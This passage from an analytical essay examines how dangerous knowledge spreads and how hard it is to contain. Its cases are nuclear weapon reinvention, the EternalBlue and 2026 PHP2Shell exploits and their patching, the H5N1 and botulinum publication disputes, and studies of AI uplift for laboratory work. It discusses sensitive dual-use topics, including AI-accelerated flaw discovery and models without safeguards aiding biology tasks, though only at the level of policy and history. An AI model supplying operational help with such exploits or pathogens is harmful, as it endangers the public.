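A country that resumed work after such a gap would have advantages that the inventors lacked, the most durable being the knowledge that a bomb can be built. According to Nautilus, Dobson later called this his team's big advantage over the wartime scientists. MacKenzie concedes that it is hard to imagine people no longer believing a bomb was possible. A team that knows this will keep going after failures that might have led the inventors to give up.

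Computers are another advantage. By the mid-1990s, anyone could cheaply buy a machine as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, along with commercial versions of some of the laboratories' programs. Today's machines are far faster. They do the arithmetic that rooms of people once did by hand, and they let a team discard bad ideas without building them. But a model's accuracy depends on the measurements behind it, and computers don't improve a machinist's manual skill. Iraq had ample computing power and still made slow progress. However, the designers' doubts about their models came mostly from work on highly refined modern weapons, and a country content with something simpler would need less accuracy.

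Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the method into a machine that anyone with some training can use. To the extent that the same happens in metalworking and electronics, a gap in weapons work matters less each decade. A related question, more pressing in biology, is whether AI systems can pass on practical laboratory skill.

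Some of the skills would also survive in other industries. People who run nuclear power stations learn to handle and machine radioactive metals, and specialists in conventional weapons and mining know a good deal about explosives. South Africa's civilian nuclear cooperation with other countries made the country's engineers more competent, though it did not directly assist the bomb programme.

Khariton's experience suggests that surviving records would help least with the tacit part of the work. They could still save years by listing failed approaches, which a finished design does not reveal. The time saved would depend on what people had written down, and the Fogbank audit suggests that people who expect to keep doing a job may record little of it.

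Given these advantages, the claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented becomes a claim about how long reinvention would take. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi claim that reinvention would be possible but much harder than people commonly think. Elsewhere they compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. After a long enough gap, intelligence agencies might detect an attempt to rearm before it succeeded. Dennis similarly argues that when a country builds its first bomb, a lack of tacit knowledge causes more failures and makes the programme slower and more expensive, but is unlikely to stop it. Both conclusions fit the evidence better than the idea that a society could simply forget the bomb.

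### Degrees of forgetting

If forgetting only makes rearmament slower, then disarmament is also irreversible only to some degree. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on an earlier proposal to measure irreversibility by how costly and difficult rearming would be. The scale runs from a state that has dismantled its warheads but kept the components, factories and staff to one that has also given up every means of producing weapons. Ritchie would extend it to include limits on civilian nuclear power, because a country with reactors and fuel plants could rearm more easily. He accepts that no process can guarantee irreversibility, since a state determined to rearm whatever the time and cost will probably succeed.

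He also borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from research on how technologies disappear. In weak decline, people have stopped making something, but the materials, skills and organisations remain, so production could restart without much difficulty. In strong decline, these have decayed too. The equipment has been scrapped and the people who understood it have retired or died, so restarting production is still possible but very hard.

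Fogbank falls between the two, because the plant and most of the experts were gone but the organisation, the budget and the reason for making the material remained. Ritchie's larger example is the American weapons complex in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, military careers in the field became less attractive, and the laboratories lost experienced people. Critics called this "structural disarmament". The government then intervened to keep a weak decline from becoming a strong one.

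Ritchie argues that irreversibility depends on a state's intentions as well as its capacity. In his view, a weapons complex lasts only as long as a government keeps paying for it, recruiting for it and believing in it. The written design doesn't need this support and will outlast the complex. Skill decays unless it is maintained, but a government that still wants the weapons can stop the decay, as the United States did. Countries that have already lost interest in the bomb are therefore the most likely to lose much of this skill, and countries whose weapons most worry their neighbours are the least likely.

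## Software exploits: EternalBlue and the PHP flaws of October 2026

Released information about a software flaw can become harmless faster than a released nuclear weapon design, because the software's maker can often fix the flaw. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its owner never intended, such as run commands on a stranger's server. An exploit is code or a method that uses the vulnerability, and a patch is an update that corrects it.

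Anyone who has a copy of an exploit can keep it after a patch comes out, and it works as well as before on every computer that still runs the old version. The exploit becomes less useful as owners install the patch. Patching can achieve this only when the mistake is in a program, since no single update could repair a weakness in the mathematics of encryption.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. It could take over another computer without a password or anyone clicking on anything. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years. According to press reports, the agency warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen its tools, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. On April 14, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue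 for anyone to download.

Owners of supported versions of Windows therefore had a free fix available for a month before the leak, but many had not installed it. On May 12, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and that every infected health service organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

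On June 27, 105 days after the patch, another program, NotPetya, did more damage. Attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used, and it spread from there to multinational firms. The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya used EternalBlue but also collected passwords from the machines it infected, so it could enter a patched computer if an unpatched one on the same network held an administrator's password.

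Each patch also protects other people's machines from a program that copies itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every infected machine would infect four others if nobody had installed the patch. With half of all machines patched, it would infect two, and the outbreak would still grow. With 80% patched, it would infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out even though the rest remained vulnerable. Outbreaks in real networks are harder to stop than this, because unpatched machines tend to be in the same organisations.

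Many owners never installed the patch. In May 2019, two years after WannaCry, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, still listed about a million machines as vulnerable. That count left out computers inside company networks, which outsiders cannot scan. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC after staff connected a new machine without checking it for malicious software. A year later, the security company Sophos was still blocking millions of WannaCry infection attempts each month. Most of the versions then in circulation could no longer encrypt files, so they did much less harm.

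### How long flaws stay secret

The NSA could use EternalBlue for years because nobody else had publicly reported the flaw it exploits. Specialists call a flaw unknown to the software's maker a zero-day. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart estimated how long such flaws stay secret. They had rare access to the records of a private group that developed exploits. The sample consisted of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

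The average zero-day in this sample lasted 6.9 years from first private discovery to public disclosure. According to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 18 months, a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, and almost 40% were still secret at the time of the study. The Intercept (2017) reported that neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely available programs came to light any sooner than others.

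Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. In Commey's terms, λ would be about 0.06 a year. If that rate stayed constant, a flaw that an agency kept secret for five years would have about a 75% chance of not being found by anyone else. This was an argument for stockpiling, because if rivals seldom find the same flaw, telling the software's maker gives up a useful weapon and protects few people. Lawfare observed that officials deciding case by case would then rarely vote to disclose what the NSA held.

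The estimate comes from one group's exploits and counts only discoveries that became public, so it misses flaws that another government found and kept secret. It also leaves out theft, which is how the NSA lost control of EternalBlue. An agency that considered only the chance of rediscovery would have underestimated the risk of keeping the exploit.

AI has since made such discoveries faster. According to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*, the US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November 2026, about four times the monthly average for 2025. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, reported finding several a week in software where it used to find a few a year.

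These counts measure discovery, not rediscovery, so they can't be used to update RAND's 5.7%. They could also be misleading about how long flaws stay secret. If researchers use AI to find many flaws that have been in software for 15 years, the average age of flaws at disclosure will rise for a while, even though a flaw that is still secret today is likely to be found sooner than before. The PHP flaws of October 2026 are an example, since they were old and several teams found them almost at once.

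### Finding the PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites whose server language is known. In October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. Their origins go back at least to a 2012 version of PHP.

PHP's developers had noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* explains that a developer found a memory problem while repairing faults that an outside audit had identified. Nobody knew how to attack it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks. Some would have broken existing websites, and others would have required changes to many add-ons written by other programmers. PHP's security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig,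 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds much of the language's development, later admitted that work had stalled and restarted for months.

The security company Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026. On August 11, one of its researchers reported that the problem did allow an attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. On August 24, the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it. Greig adds that a fourth company, Trail of Bits, also found the flaws.

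Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that the attack required a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could manage, and that AI had substantially lowered that barrier. But a consultant told ITPro (*The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*) that a human at Calif had still decided where the model should look, starting from a similar earlier bug.

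At RAND's rate, the chance that outsiders would find a given flaw within two weeks is about 0.2%. In this case, two other teams reported the flaw within 13 days after Calif found it in its audit. The comparison exaggerates the change, because these teams were not searching at random. The PHP Foundation had already begun checking the language with AI tools that year, and several companies were examining the same code with similar models. But attackers can also target popular software with similar models. A developer who learns of a serious flaw in such software can no longer assume it will stay secret for years.

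### The leak and the early fix

The PHP developers spent ten weeks preparing a fix, which they planned to publish at 14:00 UTC on October 22. They gave it in advance to the companies that package PHP for others, so that most users could update as soon as the flaws became public. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the Foundation's account of how the plan failed.

At about 15:00 on October 20, the official identification numbers of the two flaws began to spread on forums and social media, along with some false information but no technical details. One of the people who posted them, a self-employed consultant, later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. On the evening of October 20, the developers announced that they would release the fix a day early, at 14:00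 on October 21.

At about 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies circulated, and the Foundation believes they sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit. At 7:41 the next morning, the software company Chainguard published programs containing the fix, more than six hours before the agreed time. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while almost everyone else was waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted several researchers first and had released the fix to everyone, not only to paying customers.

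Neither mistake clearly harmed anyone. The Foundation examined several of the supposed exploits that circulated on the evening of October 20 and found none that worked. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, a sponsored article about the hosting company Webglobe, dates the first confirmed break-in, on a decoy server, to October 24. It also says that Amazon later traced the first attempted attack to October 17, before any of the public leaks. If that is right, either someone outside the group preparing the fix already knew about the flaws, or someone inside it had disclosed them.

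### What a fix gives away

Chainguard's early release caused anger because a fix also discloses the flaw. Anyone can compare the repaired program with the old one, and the changes point to the mistake. This no longer matters to owners who have installed the patch, but it makes an attack more likely for those who have not. IPinfo describes the days right after a fix as some of the riskiest for that reason.

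Delaying the release of a fix protects owners who would be slow to install it, because attackers can't learn about the flaw from the fix. But it leaves everyone exposed to attackers who already know about the flaw or will soon find it. When rediscovery was rare, waiting added little risk. At RAND's rate, an outsider would have only about a 1% chance of finding a given flaw during ten weeks of secrecy. If several teams with similar AI models can find the same flaw within days, waiting ten weeks is much more dangerous.

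Giving the fix to distributors in advance shortens the time between publication and installation, but more people can then leak it. If 50 organisations each independently kept an embargo with probability 0.99, the chance that all 50 kept it would be 61%. Telling fewer distributors would make a leak less likely but would leave more users without a patch on the day of release.

The two incidents also differ in what attackers received. Microsoft's patch in March 2017 revealed the flaw, but no large attack followed until the Shadow Brokers published a finished, reliable tool. The PHP fix revealed what was wrong with the code, but attackers had to build the tool themselves. This proved hard because, as a security executive told ITPro, a working attack depends on details of the particular server that an outsider cannot easily learn. Another complained that many of the exploits in circulation had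 been generated with AI by people who did not know enough to make them work.

This protection may not last. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Trail of Bits has an exploit that its chief executive calls "production-grade" and says works against ordinary server configurations. The company has not released it, but if someone stole it or built an equivalent, owners of unpatched servers would be in much the same position as Windows users in April 2017.

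### Who installed the fix

In the two weeks after the fix, IPinfo, an internet measurement company, tracked the PHP versions that websites reported. It followed 87,865 sites on versions that PHP still supported and 265,141 on older versions, for which PHP's developers offered at most a patch that owners had to build into the program themselves.

| Websites | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
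|---|---|---|
| Five networks where the hosting company updates PHP | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Four cloud providers where each owner updates PHP | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| All sites in the study on supported versions | Not reported | 49% |
| Sites on older versions | Not reported | 2.8% |

These figures are minimums, because some systems install a repair without changing the version number, particularly on older versions, and the main sample left out sites that already showed the fix on October 22. But the contrast between hosting companies and cloud customers is too large for this to explain. It probably has more to do with who installs the updates than with how much people care. A hosting company can update thousands of sites at once. Webglobe, which runs 1,200 servers, updated the supported versions in about three hours, and its customers didn't have to do anything.

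Most cloud customers who had not updated by the second day did not update later. On October 22, two thirds of the cloud sites were running a release at least four versions behind, and only 16 to 18% of those showed the fix two weeks later. Many of their owners had probably neglected updates before the flaws became public. Updating is also risky, since any change can break a working system. IPinfo mentions that, according to the US Director of National Intelligence, patching kept some systems from coming back during an outage of the NSA's internal network in November.

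IPinfo compared PHP with other cases to see what does get owners to act. In October, Google announced that its Chrome browser would soon stop trusting certain security certificates, which would have made many university websites unreachable for Chrome users. The share of the universities' addresses using those certificates fell from 88% to 9% in a week. After attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, owners took about 90% of the exposed control panels off the internet within a month. Serious flaws in the languages Java and Ruby came with no deadline and no known attack, and two weeks after the fixes were released, the number of exposed servers had fallen by 4% or less. IPinfo could not see how many of those servers had installed the fix and stayed online.

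Estimates of the number of servers at risk differ widely. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, while Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) cites a figure of more than 50 million exposed servers from the scanning company Censys. Censys found that over half of these were still unpatched in mid-November. Neither number measures how many servers an attacker could break into.

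### What attackers did

By the morning of October 26, one research group's decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to use the flaws, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Another researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but only on decoy servers he had set up to make the attack easy. SC Media UK reported no widespread exploitation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had just withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

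More serious attacks came later. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks from October 30 on Check Point security equipment, which runs PHP. The attackers installed backdoors, and some used destructive tools. Others broke into Palo Alto firewalls. The security company Dream identified dozens of compromised devices, according to Cybernews, and in one case the intruders moved on to a network affiliated with the US government. Owners may not have known that their firewalls contained PHP.

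In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The difficulty of the attack probably did more than rapid patching to limit the damage in the first weeks, because attackers still had millions of unpatched servers to choose from and mostly did not break into them. This weakens one defence of the alarm, that rapid patching prevented a disaster. But the alarm was reasonable, even if some of the predictions were wrong, because nobody knew on October 21 how long the attack would stay difficult. Some break-ins may also not have come to light yet.

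### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort countermeasures by where they interrupt the path from a capability to its consequences. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds. They devised the scheme for AI, but it applies equally well to leaked exploits because it concerns what people can do once a capability has spread.

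This scheme counts punishment as avoidance because the threat of it may deter future attackers. US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in 2018 and six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya in 2020. American police could not reach any of them, and the governments they allegedly worked for had no intention of handing them over, so the deterrent effect was probably small.

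Taking a vulnerable system offline is the quickest way to avoid an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider doing this with any system they could not fix right away. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, ITPro reports, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own advice on the flaws. This gives complete protection while the system is offline, but visitors lose the service, as they might in an attack. Keeping only the administration pages off the public internet is far less disruptive, and it would have prevented many of the firewall break-ins, which mainly affected devices with those pages exposed.

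The network company Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those on free plans, filters to block known forms of the PHP attack. In *News Archive* (2026), the PHP project warned that only an update was a complete solution. Both incidents also showed how hard it is to protect people who use old software. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014 and at first gave the patch only to XP customers who paid for extended support. It released the patch to everyone after WannaCry struck. PHP's developers published fixes for three unsupported versions on the day of the main release, but people running even older versions had to rely on volunteers or their hosting companies.

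WannaCry's spread slowed within hours because Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed and registered a web address used by the program. WannaCry tried to contact this address before doing anything else, and stopped if it got an answer. This unplanned defence worked only because WannaCry's makers had included that check, and NotPetya had no such switch.

NotPetya's victims could mainly just remedy the damage. Paying the ransom was useless because NotPetya had no working way to restore the files it encrypted. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It could rebuild its network directory, the record of who may use which machine, only because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana before NotPetya could reach the copy there. Bernardi and colleagues list redundancy, meaning spare systems and copies, among the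 remedies for attacks on infrastructure, though Maersk had the copy it needed by luck.

For PHP, the main remedy is to change any secrets the attackers may have read. One form of the attack could extract passwords and access keys from a server's memory without running any commands, so it might leave little trace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part, But its Just the Start* points out that a patch doesn't protect passwords that have already been stolen, and that thieves often sell or use them weeks later. Changing a password may not be enough, because someone who stole a record of a logged-in session can stay logged in until the owner cancels that session.

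An owner can make stolen passwords and sessions useless by changing every password and cancelling every session, as with the leaked password in the earlier example. But this is slow, often breaks programs that depend on the old passwords, and does not recover any customer records the thieves have already copied. In a separate case in Denmark, someone used a small company's access to the national population register to take data on 8.8 million people. Most of those people cannot change their personal details in the register, even though the company can replace its password.

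## Pathogen research: the H5N1 papers and the withheld botulinum sequence

A vaccine or antitoxin usually takes much longer to make than a software patch, so biologists have more reason to withhold the details of a dangerous finding until one exists. Journals faced that choice in two well-known cases. In 2012, two teams published their work on H5N1 bird flu in full, although a US advisory board had at first asked them to leave out the details. In 2013, a journal reported the discovery of an apparently new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, which was published 14 months later.

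### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about 60% of those with known infections. Until 2011, nobody knew whether it could become able to spread easily between mammals. Two teams found that it could in experiments on ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Lewis and colleagues write that Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

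The US government had funded the research and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. On December 20, 2011, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but not the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, and its members acknowledged that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before. They argued that governments would learn from the conclusions alone that they should prepare for a natural pandemic, while the details would mainly help someone who wanted to start one.

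The board was also worried about accidents. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the board feared full publication would lead more laboratories to work on such viruses. MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues* describes a further concern from board member Michael Osterholm, that only a handful of laboratories could have done the expensive and technically demanding ferret experiments, but many more could use the results. Shevlane and Dafoe would expect any attackers among these additional users to gain most from publication.

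In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people, mostly flu researchers, to Geneva to discuss the papers. The group preferred full publication because health officials could use the results to recognise worrying changes in wild viruses, and the data might help with vaccines. They also doubted that removing details would keep them secret. Both teams had used standard methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing.

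Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University, added that restricting the papers would achieve little because many flu researchers had already seen them. But the board was not worried about those researchers, and a draft passed among specialists is much harder for a stranger to find than an article in *Science*. The point about standard methods is stronger because it also applies to strangers, though only to those with enough expertise to fill the gaps.

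The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its 18 voting members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. The two sides disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority thought it did not, and so would not help anyone cause harm soon.

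They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the data to improve the monitoring of wild viruses, and feared that international cooperation on flu would suffer if other countries thought the United States was hiding useful health information. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones, so the results could distract health officials from the changes that mattered. It added that existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread.

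Osterholm voted against publishing Fouchier's paper and then complained about the meeting in a letter that someone leaked. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter. It comes from the news service of CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota research centre that Osterholm directs. He wrote that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves, and that nobody who monitored H5N1 in the field had spoken. Others had told him that the data would change little in the affected countries without major new funding. His complaint about conflicts of interest also applies to the WHO meeting. But a board that excluded flu researchers would have struggled to find anyone else who could judge the experiments.

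The journals published the papers in May and June 2012. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues judged that the arguments on both sides were still largely unresolved.

### Why the journals could not share the details selectively

*Nature* and *Science* had been willing to remove details only if the US government found a way to give them to the researchers and health officials who needed them. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported at the time that no such system existed. The WHO participants said a system would need rules about who qualified, an organisation to apply them, secure delivery to laboratories around the world, and some assurance that recipients would keep the information confidential. They concluded that nobody could build this in time for the two papers.

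US policy also had no provision for partial secrecy. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* traces the problem to a 1985 directive, under which the results of basic research were either open or classified. Classifying the flu papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

Accounts differ on how firmly this ruled out redaction. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, several of whom had served on NSABB, write in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (2013) that officials told the board redaction was not feasible, partly because export-control rules required the journals to publish everything or nothing. The board's own *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records only that officials had not yet found a way to control access but were still looking.

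In either case, the option the board had recommended in December was not available in March. Its second vote therefore doesn't show what members would have chosen if selective sharing had been possible. Both the majority and the minority asked the government to create a system for it. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in 2026, still lists secure platforms with different levels of access among its recommendations.

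### The botulinum sequence

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, causes paralysis and is the most poisonous substance known. The US government stockpiles antitoxins in case terrorists use it. Scientists had identified seven types, the last in 1970, before Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found an apparent eighth in a sample from a sick baby. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that none of the seven antitoxins available from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) neutralised it when the team tested them in mice. The team then made its own antitoxin, which protected mice but was fairly weak.

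In October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the botulinum toxin without the toxin's genetic sequence. The journal waived its rule that authors deposit sequences in a public database. The authors had proposed withholding the sequence, and the editors planned to add it once an antitoxin existed.

Branswell reported that Fouchier, whose own paper had come out the year before, asked why the journal did not wait for the antitoxin before publishing anything. One of the journal's reviewers had made a similar suggestion, to hold the whole paper for a year or two and then print it complete. David Hooper, an editor, said the journal thought it important to tell other scientists about the discovery promptly.

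The editors wrote that government agencies had approved this plan. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the US health department that officials had not seen the papers, had no authority to approve or block them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence, so the decision had been Arnon's and the journal's alone.

Arnon was not sure that the sequence would stay secret. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), an investigation based partly on internal emails, found that he had warned the editors that anyone could request it under California's public records law. He also worried about hackers, so his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its hard drives.

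### What the secrecy delayed

Arnon's team also kept the bacterial strain that made the toxin. The CDC first asked for it in 2011. In May 2012, officials from several agencies met Arnon and asked again. They wanted to know whether the stockpiled antitoxins would work. That September, an NIH official wrote to Arnon, saying he had run out of ways to pursue the matter and was close to giving up. The strain reached the CDC in January 2014.

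Outside specialists could not get the sequence either. Andreas Rummel, at Hannover Medical School, suspected that the toxin was a hybrid of known types, and Eric Johnson, at the University of Wisconsin, thought the published experiments did not establish that it was a new type, but neither could check. Rummel said that when he asked for the sequence, Arnon suggested that he search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel told NPR that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients.

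Once researchers at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin had the strain, they tested it in mice and in cultures of nerve cells. CIDRAP reports that antitoxins against types A and B together blocked its effects completely. The type A antitoxin neutralised the supposedly new toxin, and the type B antitoxin was needed because the same bacteria also made ordinary type B toxin. A licensed product containing both antitoxins also worked. The toxin turned out to be a natural hybrid, as Rummel had suspected, and a CDC scientist told KRCU (2014) that it did not seem to pose a new threat.

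Susan Maslanka, who led the new study, guessed that Arnon's team in California had used an older and weaker antitoxin, so their tests had probably not been careless. Whatever the reason for the discrepancy, a second laboratory would probably have noticed it.

Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew the CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014. The full study appeared in June 2015. In a commentary on it, Paul Keim, a former chairman of the NSABB, praised the team for recognising the danger and the journal for issuing a warning without the sensitive part. He also approved of sending the strain only to vetted laboratories, but argued that they should have received it earlier, perhaps before the papers came out, and that the team could have shared the sequence under confidentiality agreements. Because it had not, other scientists had to work out the sequence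 again.

Judging by the dates, the refusal to share the strain appears to have done more damage than the omission of the sequence from the published papers. The CDC needed at most 11 months from receiving the strain to show, at least provisionally, that an existing antitoxin worked. At that pace, if Arnon had sent the strain by the end of 2011 and the CDC could have obtained the same antitoxin then, it could have had this result by the end of 2012, almost a year before publication. The journal would have had no reason to withhold anything, and the government would have known two years sooner that its stockpile still offered protection.

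The journal's editors said they had expected Arnon to share the strain and data with reputable scientists, but they had not made this a condition of publication.

### Waiting for a countermeasure

The journals withheld the botulinum sequence, the less dangerous of the two discoveries. Botulinum toxin does not spread from person to person, and Lewis and colleagues regard the worst case as a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe. A contagious and lethal flu could kill people in every country. The cases differed mainly in practical ways. Very few people had the botulinum sequence, and an antitoxin seemed achievable because seven already existed. But copies of the flu papers were already circulating, and nobody could say when the world would be ready for an H5N1 pandemic.

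In its draft report of November 2012, the NSABB tried to set out when researchers should change or delay a publication on H5N1. It named four features: the research creates a strain that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or hard to obtain, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. The board suggested that researchers might delay publishing a finding until countermeasures were effective and widely available. By that standard alone, the two flu papers came out too early, since the board called existing countermeasures inadequate for a large H5N1 emergency in the same report. But a journal that waited for adequate countermeasures might have waited many years.

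Withholding information leaves people able to decide later whether to release it. The botulinum sequence was still secret when the CDC's tests changed the case for publishing it, so scientists could reconsider with better evidence. If new evidence in 2013 had proved the board's minority right about Fouchier's paper, nobody could have recalled it. David Relman, a board member who wrote an editorial on the botulinum papers, supported withholding to gain time, but warned that the benefit was temporary because the data would get out eventually.

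As with Toner's adaptation buffer, somebody has to use that time, in this case to develop an antitoxin. The journal planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed, but as Lewis and colleagues point out, withholding the sequence and strain left few groups able to develop one. Keim proposed two ways around this. An independent third party could hold the data and decide who received them, so that a team could not use security as an excuse to shut out competitors. Alternatively, the secrecy could expire on a fixed date, which would prevent indefinite secrecy but would also require releasing the data even if the countermeasure was not ready.

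Publication can also prompt work on countermeasures. In 2001, an Australian team trying to control mouse populations reported that it had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics thought the paper showed terrorists how to defeat the smallpox vaccine. Lewis and colleagues write that others thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

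### How an old paper becomes more usable

Every decision to publish relies on a guess about what readers will be able to do later. In September 2005, the NSABB reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus and supported open publication. By 2011, Bostrom had cited the virus's genome as an example of public information that was becoming more hazardous. In its 2012 report, the board told reviewers to consider how fast technology spreads, but nobody can forecast that for as long as a paper is available.

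Companies can make DNA from a written sequence. As synthesis gets cheaper, a published sequence can increasingly replace the physical sample a scientist once needed, which its owner could lock up, as Arnon did. Rummel doubted that the botulinum sequence alone would have been enough to make a useful weapon because of the other steps involved, but those can also get easier.

Lewis and colleagues compare a hazardous finding to one piece of a puzzle, which is less dangerous when more of the other pieces are missing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project has four difficult steps and an amateur has a 30% chance of managing each. The chance of completing all four is 0.8%. A paper that fully solves one step raises it to 2.7%, a gain of about 2 percentage points. Suppose better tools later raise the chance of managing each of the other three steps to 60%. An amateur would then succeed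 6.5% of the time without the paper and 21.6% of the time with it. The same paper now adds about 15 points, eight times as much as before.

Better tools can also substitute for the paper. If they raise an amateur's chance of completing the step it describes to 60% as well, the amateur would succeed 13% of the time without the paper, and the paper would add less than 9 percentage points. Its contribution would still have more than quadrupled. The paper becomes irrelevant only if the tools make that step easy for everyone, and by then the total risk is higher still.

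### Evidence on AI and laboratory skill

An AI model could help an amateur with several steps at once. The important question is whether it can supply tacit knowledge, the lack of which delayed weapons programmes that already had written designs. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to February 2026 and called it mixed.

On a written test about virology experiments that had gone wrong, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts it was compared with. People normally learn this kind of troubleshooting in the lab, so the result suggests that a model can put some tacit knowledge into words. But it does not show that a beginner could follow the advice, because they would have to notice and describe the relevant signs, then carry out the correction by hand.

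Uplift studies come closer to answering the question. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, and compare how well they do. Laws and treaties on biological weapons limit what researchers may test, so the tasks are usually harmless ones that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A study Anthropic published in 2025 found that models without the usual safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, and most of the differences they measured were not statistically significant.

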